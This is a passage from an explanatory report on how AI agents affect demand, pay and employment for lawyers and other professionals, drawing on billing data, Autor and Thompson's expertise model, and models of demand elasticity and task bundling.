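# AI Agents, Demand for Lawyers and Other Professionals, and the Value of Expertise

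## How professionals earn fees from routine work, and what AI agents do

Lawyers, accountants, tax advisers and management consultants sell expertise, the ability to do tasks that most workers cannot do without training or certification. Expertise takes years to acquire. An American lawyer typically spends four years at college and three at law school, then sits a bar exam, and even then few clients would trust the new graduate with an important case. Yet much of the work these professionals charge for is routine, meaning that it recurs and follows a known pattern, such as a first pass through a set of documents or drafting a standard contract. Routine work may still require training. AI agents, systems that use tools and documents to carry out tasks of many steps by themselves, can now do a growing part of it. The effect on these professionals depends first on how their firms make money.

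### Fees and the pyramid

Most law firms charge by the hour. Each lawyer records their hours, the firm multiplies them by an hourly rate, a partner writes off whatever the client is unlikely to accept, and the client pays some or all of the rest. The average amount a firm collects per hour worked is its realised rate. The alternative is a fixed or flat fee, which the firm quotes in advance for the whole job. *The 2000 hour problem*, a post on Thomson Reuters' blog for law firms, puts hourly billing at 90 per cent of legal spending.

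Flat fees are most common where legal work is most predictable. *Reports of the Billable Hour's Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds* (Ambrogi, 2026) covers billing at more than 60,000 small and midsized law firms, most of them American. In the first half of 2026, flat fees made up 87.7 per cent of invoices at firms that handle traffic offences and 64 per cent at immigration firms, compared with 6.7 per cent in civil litigation and 2.8 per cent in family law.

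The type of fee determines who gains when a routine task gets faster. If a contract takes a lawyer ten hours at $400 an hour and an agent cuts that to four, a firm that bills by the hour invoices $1,600 instead of $4,000. It then has to raise its rate, find more work or accept less revenue. A firm that charges a fixed fee of $4,000 still collects the full amount and has six hours free for other paid work, at least until a competitor quotes less.

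Larger firms also profit from leverage, the number of junior professionals whose billed work supports each partner. Equity partners own the firm and divide its profits. Associates, the salaried lawyers below them, do most of the searching, reading and drafting, and the firm bills their time for well above what it costs. To use invented but plausible figures, suppose an associate costs $350,000 a year in salary and overheads and bills 1,800 hours, for each of which the firm collects $400. That associate brings in $720,000, or $370,000 more than they cost. Four such associates leave $1.48 million for the partner above them, in addition to anything the partner bills. Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins, in the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *From up or out to up and out* (2026), describe the associates at the base of this pyramid as subsidising the partners at the top. Under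 the "up or out" system that goes with it, associates who do not bring in enough to earn promotion leave the firm.

At the firms that the Thomson Reuters Institute tracks, associates worked 1.47 hours for every hour an equity partner worked in the second quarter of 2026 (Miranda, 2026, *Q2 2026 LFFI analysis*). Non-equity partners, who have the title but no share of ownership, worked another 0.91. The associate figure had reached a record 1.55 at the end of 2025. Associates and non-equity partners were doing more of the work, relative to equity partners, in the years when firms were buying AI.

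The hierarchy also raises output, because juniors handle the ordinary problems and leave the most experienced lawyers free to work on the hard ones. Garicano and Hubbard (2016), in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, estimated that this division of labour raises production by at least 30 per cent compared with offices where lawyers do not specialise by level. It also widens the earnings gap, raising the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median from 3.7 to 4.8. An agent that handled the ordinary problems could in principle give a partner the same benefit without the associates. The associates would then lose training as well as fees, because junior work has always provided both, as the law professor Nik Guggenberger pointed out in Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline*.

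Accounting, tax and consulting firms divide work much as law firms do. Junior auditors check samples of transactions against invoices and bank records, junior tax staff assemble returns, and consulting analysts build spreadsheets and slides. A partner then signs the audit opinion or presents the recommendation. Fixed fees are more common in these firms than in law, so when a job takes fewer junior hours, the firm tends to benefit first, through a higher profit margin.

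Junior lawyers do the routine tasks in a legal matter. When one company buys another, they look up the law that applies (research), read the target company's contracts for awkward obligations (due diligence) and write first drafts of the purchase agreement. In a lawsuit, they sort through thousands of emails to find the ones relevant to the case (document review). A more senior lawyer advises the client whether to go ahead, negotiates the terms, argues before the judge and is responsible for the result.

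Routine tasks make up a small share of the hours that large law firms bill. Remus and Levy's *Can Robots Be Lawyers?* uses 2014 billing data, which Legal IT Insider's *How much of what lawyers do can be automated* reproduces. At firms with more than 1,000 lawyers, document review took 4.1 per cent of invoiced hours, drafting 5.0, due diligence 2.0 and research 0.5, for a total of less than 12 per cent. Legal analysis and strategy alone took over a quarter. Remus and Levy assumed that technology would cut lawyers' time by 85 per cent in document review, and by 19 per cent in a middle group of tasks that included drafting, due diligence, research and analysis and made up about 40 per cent of hours. Together, these cuts would remove about 11 per cent of all the hours a firm bills. If the middle group were also cut by 85 per cent, the total would be 37 per cent. The data predate language models,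 but the calculation still shows that the effect on billed hours depends far more on how much of the analysis an agent can do than on document review.

Remus and Levy thought the core of a lawyer's job was safe from automation. Legal Futures' *Robot takeover of lawyers' work "unlikely to be as far-reaching or as fast as predicted"* reported their view that computers could not counsel a client, understand the client's interests, give reasons or deal with the legal system. At least one of those limits no longer holds, because language models now give reasons fluently, though not always good ones.

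### Assistants and agents

An AI assistant answers one request at a time, whereas an agent takes an assignment and works out the steps. Suppose, for example, that a manufacturer's legal department is reviewing a 40-page supply agreement drafted by the supplier. The department has a playbook that sets out which terms the company accepts, which it refuses, and what wording it offers instead.

With an assistant, the lawyer runs the review. The lawyer asks for a summary of the liability clause, compares it with the playbook, asks for a version that caps liability at the value of the contract, pastes the result into the document and moves on to the next clause. If the liability clause depends on a definition thirty pages earlier, the lawyer has to notice that. The assistant saves a few minutes at each step, but the lawyer still has to take every one.

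A lawyer using an agent gives it the agreement and the playbook and asks for a review. Microsoft's agent goes through the agreement clause by clause, flags provisions that depart from the playbook and writes replacements as tracked changes, with links to the source language so that the lawyer can check each one (Chauhan, 2026, *Word: Legal Agent in Frontier*). The lawyer then accepts or rejects the edits. One of Microsoft's own lawyers said that a review that might initially take an hour can often take several minutes (Ambrogi, 2026, *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*). Over six months of early access, about 1,800 users kept roughly seven in ten of the suggested edits and had to judge which ones to reject.

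Agents also work across many files. Move the Needle's *Legora raises $550m to put AI agents to work in law firms* (2026) describes how an agent from Legora, a Swedish legal AI company, reviews contracts before an acquisition. After a lawyer describes the assignment, the agent chooses its tools, pulls obligations and unusual terms into a table, links each finding to its source document and helps prepare a list of issues for the lawyers to review. A team of associates does much the same work in due diligence. Tests are needed to show how reliably agents complete it, and Microsoft, for one, published no results on an independent legal benchmark.

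By late 2026 both specialist and general AI companies were selling such products. Harvey, the best-funded specialist, had more than 3,000 customers (Ambrogi, 2026, *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*), and Legora had over 2,400 firms and in-house legal teams. The general AI companies followed, Anthropic with Claude for Legal in May, Google with Gemini Enterprise for Legal in August, OpenAI with Astra for Law in September and Microsoft with Copilot for Legal in October. *OpenAI launches legal-focused AI platform, escalating race for law firm users* (Reuters, 2026) described Astra for Law as a tool for research and for drafting advice. An International Legal Technology Association survey of over 500 firms found that 94 per cent were using or exploring generative AI (Ambrogi, 2026, *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?*). Among firms with 700 or more lawyers, 88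 per cent named Microsoft 365 Copilot, 84 per cent Harvey and 64 per cent Claude. Among firms with fewer than 50 lawyers, 22 per cent named Harvey.

A firm can own one of these products without delegating work to an agent. Harvey's software can serve as a chatbot or an agent, and Law360's *Addleshaw Goddard, Harvey Partner On Firmwide AI Adoption* describes what the London firm is giving more than 3,400 staff as chatbot software. Surveys of agent use disagree widely. Furman, in *Law Firms and Legal Departments Dip Toes Into Agentic AI*, reported that 15 per cent of over 1,500 organisations, including law firms, tax firms and corporate departments, already used agents. Legal IT Insider's *RSGI's second Harvey report shows jump in adoption* (2026) gives a figure of 68 per cent, but Harvey commissioned that research and all 87 respondents were its customers. Blake (2026), in *Full Generative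 AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms*, covered the depth of generative AI adoption rather than agent use, reporting in November that 28 per cent of American firms with 20 or more lawyers had fully implemented generative AI across several practice areas, up from 11 per cent a year earlier.

Clients also have AI tools, and a client who can run a first review in-house has less reason to pay a law firm for one. Everlaw, a software vendor, surveyed 300 in-house lawyers and other legal staff at American companies for its *In-House Innovation Report*, and 86 per cent said their teams used generative AI for legal work, up from 52 per cent in 2025. Some law firms supply such tools themselves. Axios reported that A&O Shearman has built agents with Harvey to sell to clients and to other law firms.

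### Skill, licence and reputation

Long education gives professionals skill, a licence to practise and, with time, a reputation that clients rely on. Each keeps most people out of the work, but agents directly affect only the first. A purchasing manager with an agent and a good playbook may produce a contract draft that used to take a lawyer, which would make drafting skill less scarce. The manager still cannot represent the company in court or sign an audit opinion, because the law generally reserves those acts for licence holders. And a board about to spend a billion dollars may want a well-known firm's name on the advice even if software wrote most of it, because bad advice could damage the firm's reputation and the firm has insurance that can pay out.

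Practising lawyers stress accountability and reputation. In LexisNexis' *Scaling up*, which draws on a mid-2026 survey of 543 British legal professionals, a Freshfields partner insists that a qualified lawyer must stay accountable for the work. Bhavisa Patel of Eversheds Sutherland says, "No firm wants to be known for using AI badly." The share of respondents worried about inaccurate output had risen from 57 per cent at the start of 2024 to 83 per cent, even though 94 per cent had adopted AI tools. If that worry is justified, much of the value lost from drafting a document stays with whoever can vouch for it. However, lawyers sell that assurance and LexisNexis sells legal sources, so both may benefit from this view.

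Some professionals, such as management consultants, need no licence, so only skill and reputation protect their fees. In the United States, almost anyone may prepare tax returns for a fee, but only a licensed accountant may audit a listed company. If AI agents make skill cheaper, fees will probably fall first for work that requires no licence.

### Hours, prices, jobs and pay

Predictions that AI will replace lawyers tend to run together four outcomes: the hours of work, the price of an hour, the number of people employed and what they earn. A simple identity helps to keep them apart:

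fee income = number of lawyers × hours per lawyer × realised rate

Pay then depends on how the firm, after its other costs, divides that income between partners, associates and everyone else.

Suppose agents cut the hours lawyers spend on each matter by 30 per cent. If clients bring the same number of matters, total hours also fall by 30 per cent, and the firm can employ fewer lawyers or give each of them less work. If cheaper service brings in 43 per cent more matters, total hours stay about the same. The price of an hour may rise because senior lawyers do the remaining work. Average pay could then rise even while the firm hires fewer associates.

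Billed and recorded hours can move in opposite directions. In the billing data that Ambrogi reported, the largest firms, those with eleven or more employees, billed nearly 12 per cent more hours in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, although they recorded slightly fewer hours. They billed a larger share of their recorded time, and their hourly rates did not change. The leverage ratio also needs careful interpretation because, as Miranda notes, it can rise while the average lawyer's hours hold steady or fall.

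Many forecasts start from exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. The standard method comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2023), and *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) updates it. Each task scores 1 if a general-purpose AI system could at least halve the time it takes at equal quality, ½ if that would need further software, integration or the ability to process images, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average of these scores, weighted by the working time each task takes. A lawyer who spends 40 per cent of the week on tasks that score 1, 20 per cent on tasks that score ½ and the rest on tasks that score 0 has an exposure of 0.5. Halving the time spent on the tasks that score 1 would free 20 per cent of that lawyer's week, and halving it on the tasks that score ½ as well would free 30 per cent, still less than half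 the week.

Legal occupations score 0.60 for exposure in one version of the new index, compared with 0.49 in the 2023 benchmark. The score for paralegals, who support lawyers but aren't qualified as lawyers, rises from 0.53 to 0.86, while the score for court reporters drops from 0.96 to 0.21. The results depend heavily on the weight of ½ given to tasks that need further software or vision, which Mouchel and colleagues call "a choice that no data can settle". In the same version of the index, 8.6 million American workers are in occupations with exposure above 0.5 if those tasks count for nothing, and 45 million if they count in full.

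Even a perfectly accurate exposure score would not show which of the four outcomes to expect, and Mouchel and colleagues say that exposure is neither displacement nor a forecast of wages. The score records that a task could take half as long. It does not measure whether the firm bills by the hour, how many more matters clients would bring at a lower price, or whether a licensed person has to sign. Comparisons across occupations do not supply this information either. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) found that better-paid occupations tend to be more exposed, which is about equally consistent with AI threatening high earners and with AI being a tool for them. It found no clear relation between exposure and the number of people an occupation employs.

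The score also doesn't show which tasks remain. Two occupations could have the same exposure even if AI takes the simplest work from one and the hardest from the other. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) takes up the objection, from work by David Autor and Neil Thompson, that the expertise required by the remaining tasks may predict wages and employment better than the tasks AI has taken over.

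## When automating a task raises or lowers the value of expertise

David Autor and Neil Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that pay depends on which tasks a machine takes over as well as on how many. Automating the easier part of a job makes the people who can do the harder part more valuable, while automating the harder part lowers pay because more people can do what remains. Autor and Thompson set this out in a formal model and tested it on American data from roughly 1980 to 2018.

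### A model of expertise

In the model, expertise lies on a single scale from 0 to 1. A worker at level *e* can do every task rated *e* or lower and no task rated higher. For example, a senior accountant can enter figures in a ledger, but a data-entry clerk cannot resolve a tax dispute. Generic tasks, such as greeting a customer, fall below the scale. Anyone can do them, and by assumption machines never take them over.

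Each occupation combines generic tasks with expert tasks up to some maximum level of expertise, and each worker must do every task that a machine does not. Someone who cannot do the hardest remaining task produces nothing in that occupation, so that task sets the entry requirement. Employers could in principle split up jobs and give each task to the cheapest person able to do it, but this is often impractical. For example, Autor and Thompson note that nobody makes a living from managing other people's expense receipts, because only the traveller knows what each one was for.

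When a task is automated in the model, machines replace the worker in it completely, and employers no longer need anyone with the skill to do it. Machines can do every expert task rated *I* or lower on the scale, and *I* rises over time.

If *I* rises from 0.3 to 0.4, workers in an occupation whose hardest task is rated 0.6 stop doing the tasks between those levels and spread their time over the rest. For example, if a machine takes over one of four tasks that took equal time, a worker has a third more time for each of the other three. Each worker produces more, and if customers buy enough of the extra output, an hour of work is worth more. Nobody new can enter because the job still requires a level of 0.6, so pay rises for the people already in it.

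Once *I* passes 0.6, only generic tasks remain, and anyone can do those. Employment jumps as people move in from other low-paid work, and pay drops to what unskilled workers could earn elsewhere, even though each worker produces more than before. In this model, an occupation gains from automation until it loses its last expert task, and then its pay falls all at once.

In Autor and Thompson's equations, removing inexpert tasks does not by itself shrink the pool of qualified workers, though they usually say it does. The hardest task remains, so the same people qualify, and employment falls only relative to occupations that have just opened up to more workers. For the pool to shrink, something else has to change. For example, a clerk who is weak at reconciling accounts might get by when it takes an hour a day, but not when it takes all day. The data are closer to this version because they measure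 the average expertise of an occupation's tasks, not the expertise needed for the hardest one.

### Two kinds of clerk

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine work in 1980. Accounting clerks recorded transactions, reconciled bank statements and compiled tables. Software took over much of the basic bookkeeping, leaving them to solve problems such as why two sets of figures disagree. Inventory clerks checked goods against specifications, kept running inventories and worked out prices. Software and handheld scanners took over the calculations, leaving them mainly to count, weigh and stock shelves.

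| Occupation in the United States | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Between 1980 and 2018, accounting clerks' pay rose by 39 per cent while their numbers fell by almost a third. Over the same period, the number of inventory clerks nearly tripled and their pay fell by 13 per cent. Inventory clerks went from earning 9 per cent more than accounting clerks to earning about a third less. An exposure score calculated in 1980 would have rated both occupations highly and would not have predicted that their pay and employment would move in opposite directions.

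Proofreading, which is closer to legal work, followed the same course as accounting. Autor and Thompson's 2026 lecture, also called *Expertise*, shows that the number of American proofreaders fell by 60 per cent between 1980 and 2018, while their real pay rose by 44 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in other occupations. Proofreaders no longer did simple tasks such as laying the proof and the original side by side on a reading board, but they still had to judge grammar and check references.

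Average pay for accounting clerks rose 39 per cent, but that does not mean a typical clerk got a 39 per cent raise. If the least skilled clerks left, the average would go up without anyone earning more. Across all occupations, Autor and Thompson tried to separate the effect of raises from the effect of changes in who does the job. They found signs of both, but their data were too imprecise to tell how much each contributed. If law firms hired fewer juniors, lawyers' average pay would likewise go up because the average lawyer would be more senior.

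### Measuring expertise by vocabulary

To test the model beyond a few examples, Autor and Thompson needed a measure of expertise that did not just reflect pay or schooling, so they used the vocabulary of task descriptions. Specialists coin words for things they discuss often and outsiders seldom mention, so a description full of rare words probably describes specialised work. The words also have to belong to a particular field, as "elasticity" does, since it appears mostly in economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it is a poor sign of expertise because writers use it in subjects from law to medicine.

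The word frequencies come from a guide to American school and college texts, where "color" appears almost 1,000 times as often as "luminance". Autor and Thompson adjusted for rare words that most nine- and ten-year-olds know, then averaged the scores over the words in each task, the tasks in each job title and the titles in each of 303 occupations. They expressed the result in standard deviations, a measure of how widely occupations differ. Occupations that scored one standard deviation higher for expertise paid about 16 per cent more in 1980 and 31 per cent more in 2018. Among occupations with similarly educated workers, the gaps were 14 and 17 per cent, which suggests that the measure captures more than years of schooling.

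The method also makes mistakes. "Mop" is a fairly rare word, though mopping takes little training. Managers' tasks, such as "prepare plans", are described in everyday words, and among managers, the occupations that the method rates as more expert tend to pay less. The method could also underrate some of a senior lawyer's most valuable work, such as advising a client or negotiating a price, because that work sounds ordinary when written down.

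The task descriptions come from two government catalogues, the 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and the 2018 edition of its successor, the O*NET database. The two rarely describe the same task in the same words, so Autor and Thompson used a language model to convert each description into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, then measured how far apart the old and new tasks were. They checked 600 proposed matches by hand to set the cutoff for a match. A 1977 task with no close match in 2018 counts as removed, and a 2018 task with no close match in 1977 counts as added. File clerks, for example, stopped operating keypunches to put data on cards and started typing data into computer systems. They still put papers into filing cabinets, although the later catalogue words this task differently.

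### Effects on pay and employment

Pay rose and employment fell in occupations whose tasks became more expert. Autor and Thompson estimate that an increase of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise went with about 18 per cent higher pay, compared with similar occupations whose number of tasks changed by the same amount. Removing inexpert tasks and adding expert ones each went with higher pay, while removing expert tasks and adding inexpert ones each went with lower pay. An increase in expertise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with about 5 per cent fewer jobs.

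These patterns hold on average, but individual occupations vary widely. The change in expertise alone accounts for less than 4 per cent of the differences in pay growth between occupations and about 2 per cent of the differences in employment growth, so it would be a poor basis for forecasting what will happen to any single profession.

If expertise stayed the same, an occupation that gained 10 per cent more tasks had about 3 per cent higher pay and 14 per cent more jobs. Extra tasks raise both pay and employment because employers want more people to do the added work, whereas extra expertise raises pay but lowers employment because it limits who can do the work. Changes in the number of tasks and changes in their expertise were almost unrelated across occupations, which made it possible to estimate the two effects separately.

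File clerks, for example, had lost 13 per cent of their 1977 tasks by 2018. Because these were mostly easy tasks, the loss raised the occupation's average expertise by 0.23 standard deviations. Autor and Thompson's estimates for removed tasks imply that the gain in expertise should have raised pay by about 3.4 per cent and the loss of tasks should have lowered it by about 3 per cent, although the second estimate is imprecise. The two effects on pay nearly cancel, but both changes reduce employment, by a predicted total of about 30 per cent. Losing easy tasks therefore raises pay only if the remaining work becomes expert enough to outweigh the reduction in tasks.

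These are correlations, and tasks, pay and employment might have changed together for some other reason, such as foreign competition. Autor and Thompson therefore looked for a change they could predict in advance and chose the loss of routine tasks, which made up about half of all tasks in 1977 and two-thirds of those removed by 2018. For each occupation, they calculated how average expertise would change if every routine task vanished. It would rise by about two standard deviations for accounting clerks and fall by about as much for payroll clerks, who earned slightly more in 1980, according to figures in their lecture.

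Relative to other occupations, pay rose where the calculation predicted a gain in expertise and fell where it predicted a loss. The result for employment is fragile, because it appears only after Autor and Thompson drop four occupations, including telephone operators and office-machine operators, in which automation and trade eliminated a very large share of the jobs. The full sample shows no detectable effect. The four occupations do not fit the model, which assumes that every occupation keeps some work that machines cannot do. But they may be a better guide than the other occupations to what happens if agents learn to do nearly everything in a job.

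### Contract review in a law firm

Whether a task counts as expert depends on the rest of the job, so automating it can raise the value of one person's expertise and lower that of another in the same office. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of proofreading, which is an inexpert task for a professor and an expert one for an editorial assistant. Contract review may work the same way in a law firm.

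Suppose we rate the expertise each task requires on an invented scale of 0 to 10. A partner reviews contracts against a client's playbook (5), advises clients (8) and negotiates (9), for an average of 7.3. A paralegal reviews contracts (5), organises exhibits (2) and tracks filing deadlines (2), for an average of 3. If an agent takes over contract review, the partner's average rises to 8.5 and the paralegal's falls to 2.

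The partner has more time for advice and negotiation, which no more people can do than before. The paralegal is left with work that many office workers could do, so the firm can recruit more widely and pay less. It might also employ more people in the role. New associates are closer to the paralegal's position, since contract review is one of the harder things they do in their first year, though it may be a chore for an associate with five more years of experience.

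This assumes that the agent completes the review and nobody needs to check it. Users of Microsoft's legal agent still had to decide which of its edits to reject, which requires knowing how to review a contract. While that remains true, a firm needs fewer hours of contract review, but the entry requirement in the model does not fall. The job does not open up to less trained workers, and those who do the checking keep some scarcity value.

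A more capable agent could improve the paralegal's position. Autor and Thompson expect that AI able to diagnose complex conditions would lower doctors' pay, because diagnosis is one of doctors' expert tasks. They expect it could also raise the pay of nurse practitioners who took on work that only doctors do now. Similarly, a paralegal with an agent good at legal analysis could take work from lawyers. But being able to do the work might not be enough, because the expertise a job requires can also depend on occupational licensing, as *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out.

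Partners also differ from the workers in the model because part of their income comes from hours that other people bill. If associates billed much of their time for reviewing contracts, an agent that took over the review and made a partner's judgement more valuable would also remove some of the partner's margin on that time, unless the firm could charge for the agent's work. The partner's income could therefore fall even as their expertise became more valuable.

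### Taxi drivers and the Knowledge

Software replaced the core skill of London's taxi drivers. *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise* (Autor, 2024) uses them to illustrate "stranded expertise". Drivers of the city's black cabs must pass an exam called the Knowledge, which involves memorising 25,000 streets and 100,000 landmarks, according to Euronews (2018). This takes three years on average, about as long as a law degree, NZ Herald reported. A private-hire licence, which covers Uber drivers, takes about three months and does not require the Knowledge. Satellite navigation gave private-hire drivers much of the same ability to find their way.

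During Uber's expansion in London, new drivers came in with the easier private-hire licence. The Daily Herald reported that the number of private-hire drivers rose by more than a third in three years, to over 92,000, while the number of black-cab drivers stayed at about 25,000. Euronews put the number of private-hire drivers at more than 113,000 by June 2018. Quartz's *A London taxi driver needs to memorize 25,000 streets* reports that applications to study for the Knowledge fell by 20 per cent. The black-cab drivers' trade association estimated that Uber had cut their earnings by about 10 per cent in the daytime and up to 25 per cent at night. The association was complaining about Uber at the time, so its estimate may be high.

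Navigation software also accounts for only part of the change. The British think tank Policy Exchange (2016) pointed out that minicabs had undercut black cabs for decades without doing them much damage, and it attributed Uber's appeal to predictability, convenience and marketing. An app that brings a car to the door within minutes would have won passengers even if all its drivers had passed the Knowledge.

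The number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs grew by 249 per cent between 1980 and 2018, compared with 49 per cent for other occupations, according to Autor and Thompson's lecture. Most of the increase came after 2000. Drivers' real pay rose by 16 per cent, compared with 20 per cent elsewhere, so it fell by only about 3 per cent relative to other workers' pay. Cheaper and more convenient rides probably attracted enough extra passengers to absorb most of the new drivers. These figures fit well with the prediction that many more people enter an occupation when software replaces an expert task, but only weakly with the prediction that pay falls.

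London's taxi trade may be the closer parallel for a profession with a protected licence. The number of black-cab drivers hardly changed, and the competition came from people doing similar work under a different licence.

### Demand and the order of automation

Autor and Thompson's model depends on the assumption that the elasticity of demand for each occupation's output is greater than one, so that customers spend more in total when the price falls. If clients respond less strongly than that, lawyers' total hours can fall even as each contract gets cheaper. The remaining work may require more expertise, but there will not be enough of it for everyone able to do it.

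Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employment of accounting clerks may have fallen because businesses needed only so much bookkeeping, and not because too few people were qualified. The number of accounting clerks multiplied by their hourly pay fell by about 5 per cent over 38 years, while the same total for inventory clerks more than doubled, which gives some support to this explanation. But the total does not measure demand directly, because part of what businesses spent on bookkeeping went to software instead of clerks. Weak demand alone also would not explain why accounting clerks' pay rose, unless the less skilled clerks left the occupation first.

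A further difficulty is that the data end in 2018. Until then, most software could only follow rules that someone had written, which helps to explain why computers removed so many routine tasks. Current AI systems learn from examples. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson accept that such systems can pick up skills that people use but cannot explain. Judging whether an odd clause matters to a particular client may be one such skill.

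Agents might therefore take over easy and hard tasks from the same job at about the same time. If they took over contract review, legal research and much of the analysis together, the average expertise of a lawyer's remaining tasks could rise, fall or stay the same. But the lawyer would have fewer tasks, which, based on the historical estimates, means fewer jobs and probably lower pay. Even if agents did start with the easy work, lawyers might gain only briefly, since in the model the gains end when the last expert task is automated. Autor and Thompson mention chess and Go, where teams of people and computers briefly beat either alone.

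PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) classifies 52 per cent of advertised jobs as "democratised", meaning that AI takes on the more expert tasks, and 22 per cent as "professionalised", meaning that it takes on the simpler ones. If that is right, more jobs resemble the inventory clerk's than the accounting clerk's. However, the classification is based on estimates of what AI can do, and does not show that employers have handed those tasks over to it.

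PwC's method draws on work by Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey, who analysed hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Advertisements for occupations with many exposed tasks fell by an average of 6.1 per cent, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs*. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), pay rose more over the following two and a half years in jobs where the exposed tasks were the less skilled ones. That agrees with the model, though the effect is small.

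Lower barriers to entry need not reduce pay if AI also makes each worker much more productive. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, describe this as a race between productivity and scarcity. A lawyer who can handle twice as many matters could earn more even if more people could do the work, as long as clients had enough matters to bring.

The model's predictions have been less accurate for junior software developers. Basic programming is an expert task for them but an inexpert one for senior engineers, so Autor and Thompson predicted that AI would lower entry-level pay and might increase employment, as people without deep technical skills entered the field. But *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) found that vacancies for junior developers fell by 14 to 15 per cent relative to those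 for senior developers after ChatGPT's release. ProMarket reports that Hosseini and Lichtinger found something similar across a wider range of American firms, where junior employment fell sharply after the firms adopted generative AI.

Vacancy counts would leave out people who now build software without being developers, such as an accountant who writes a program with an agent's help, so they may have missed some of the predicted entry. But employers may also have found that once AI does a junior's hardest task, too little work remains to justify a junior position. If law firms conclude the same about contract review, they will hire fewer new associates instead of opening the job to people with less training.

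## Economic models of demand, job boundaries and who does the work

Autor and Thompson assume that customers respond strongly to lower prices, but legal clients may not. Other economists have modelled who does the work once agents can do part of it. In law, that could be a partner, an associate, an agent or the client.

### Prices and hours

The elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose AI cuts the hours each matter takes by 40 per cent and firms pass the whole saving on to clients. A contract that took ten hours at $400 an hour now takes six, and its price falls from $4,000 to $2,400. If the elasticity is the same at every price, the number of matters grows by a factor of 0.6 to the power of minus the elasticity. Each matter takes 0.6 times as long as before, so

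total hours as a share of the old total = 0.6^(1 − elasticity)

At an elasticity of 1, work on extra matters exactly replaces the hours saved. If firms keep half the saving, the price falls by only 20 per cent, so clients bring fewer extra matters. Total hours then return to their earlier level only if the elasticity exceeds about 2.3.

| Elasticity of demand | Total hours if the price falls 40% | Total hours if the price falls 20% |
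|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77% of the old level | 67% |
| 1 | 100% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 129% | 84% |
| 2.3 | 194% | 100% |

With the smaller price cut, a firm collects $3,200 for six hours of work, or $533 an hour instead of $400. At an elasticity of 1, lawyers would work a quarter fewer hours for the same total fees. Strong fee income would therefore not prove that demand for lawyers was steady.

Optimists often appeal to the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power. *The Biggest Misconception in the AI Jobs Debate*, from the investment firm William Blair, applies the idea to radiology. If AI made analysing a scan almost free, doctors might scan patients more often, and radiologists could end up with more work.

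Cheaper legal work will lead clients to buy more of it if the elasticity of demand is above zero. For lawyers to work more hours, the elasticity has to be above one, and higher still if firms keep part of the saving. There seems to be no good estimate of the elasticity for legal services, and it probably varies a lot between kinds of work. Cheaper due diligence is unlikely to persuade a company to buy a competitor, since legal fees are a small part of the cost of an acquisition. But a landlord with fifty leases that no lawyer has read might have them all reviewed at $50 each.

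People may also do the extra work without lawyers. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) models a person with a legal claim who can hire a lawyer, go to court alone or drop the claim. As an invented example, suppose a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins 70 per cent of the time, while someone who goes to court alone wins 30 per cent of the time and puts in drafting effort worth $6,000. People with claims worth less than about $14,300 drop them and everyone else hires a lawyer, so nobody goes to court alone.

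If AI reduces the drafting effort to $1,500, anyone with a claim worth between $5,000 and $21,250 does best by going to court alone. Some of these people would otherwise have dropped the claim, and others would have hired a lawyer. More claims therefore reach court, but fewer claimants pay for a lawyer. Defendants may need lawyers to answer the new claims, so total demand for lawyers could rise or fall.

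### Document review in litigation

Software had taken over much of document review, a routine legal task, before language models arrived. In American lawsuits, each side has to hand over documents relevant to the case, and associates used to find them by reading boxes of paper. Email multiplied the number of documents, so firms began to use software that removed duplicates and searched for keywords.

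In predictive coding, which came later, a lawyer marks a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software learns from the sample and ranks the rest. Lawyers then read the documents at the top of the ranking and spot-check the others. A federal judge in New York approved the method in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* in 2012.

By 2014, document review was already a small share of the largest firms' invoiced hours in Remus and Levy's data. Software may explain this, but outsourcing may too. Firms and clients sent much of the work to contract lawyers and specialist vendors, who were cheaper and whose hours often don't appear on a law firm's invoices. Zhang and colleagues point out that companies were dividing their legal work among different suppliers well before generative AI.

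We can't infer the elasticity of demand from the history of document review either. The cost of reviewing each document fell while the number of documents soared, but mostly the number grew because people were writing more emails. The amount of review litigants buy also depends partly on what their opponents request and what the court allows. If searching gets cheaper, each side can request more from the other, and total hours may rise without either side getting a better result.

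### When a task can be split off from a job

Document review was fairly easy to separate from the rest of an associate's job. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that AI's effect on an occupation depends on how hard it is to separate tasks in this way. In their model, a job consists of two tasks. AI can either assist with one task while a person remains responsible for both, or do that task by itself and leave the person with the other.

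A job is a weak bundle if its tasks are cheap to separate, in which case AI takes over one task and the job narrows. If separation is expensive, the job is a strong bundle, and AI makes the worker better at it while the worker keeps the whole job and a larger share of what customers pay. In the model, AI displaces workers from weak bundles only if demand is sufficiently inelastic, so the result still depends on how many more matters clients bring.

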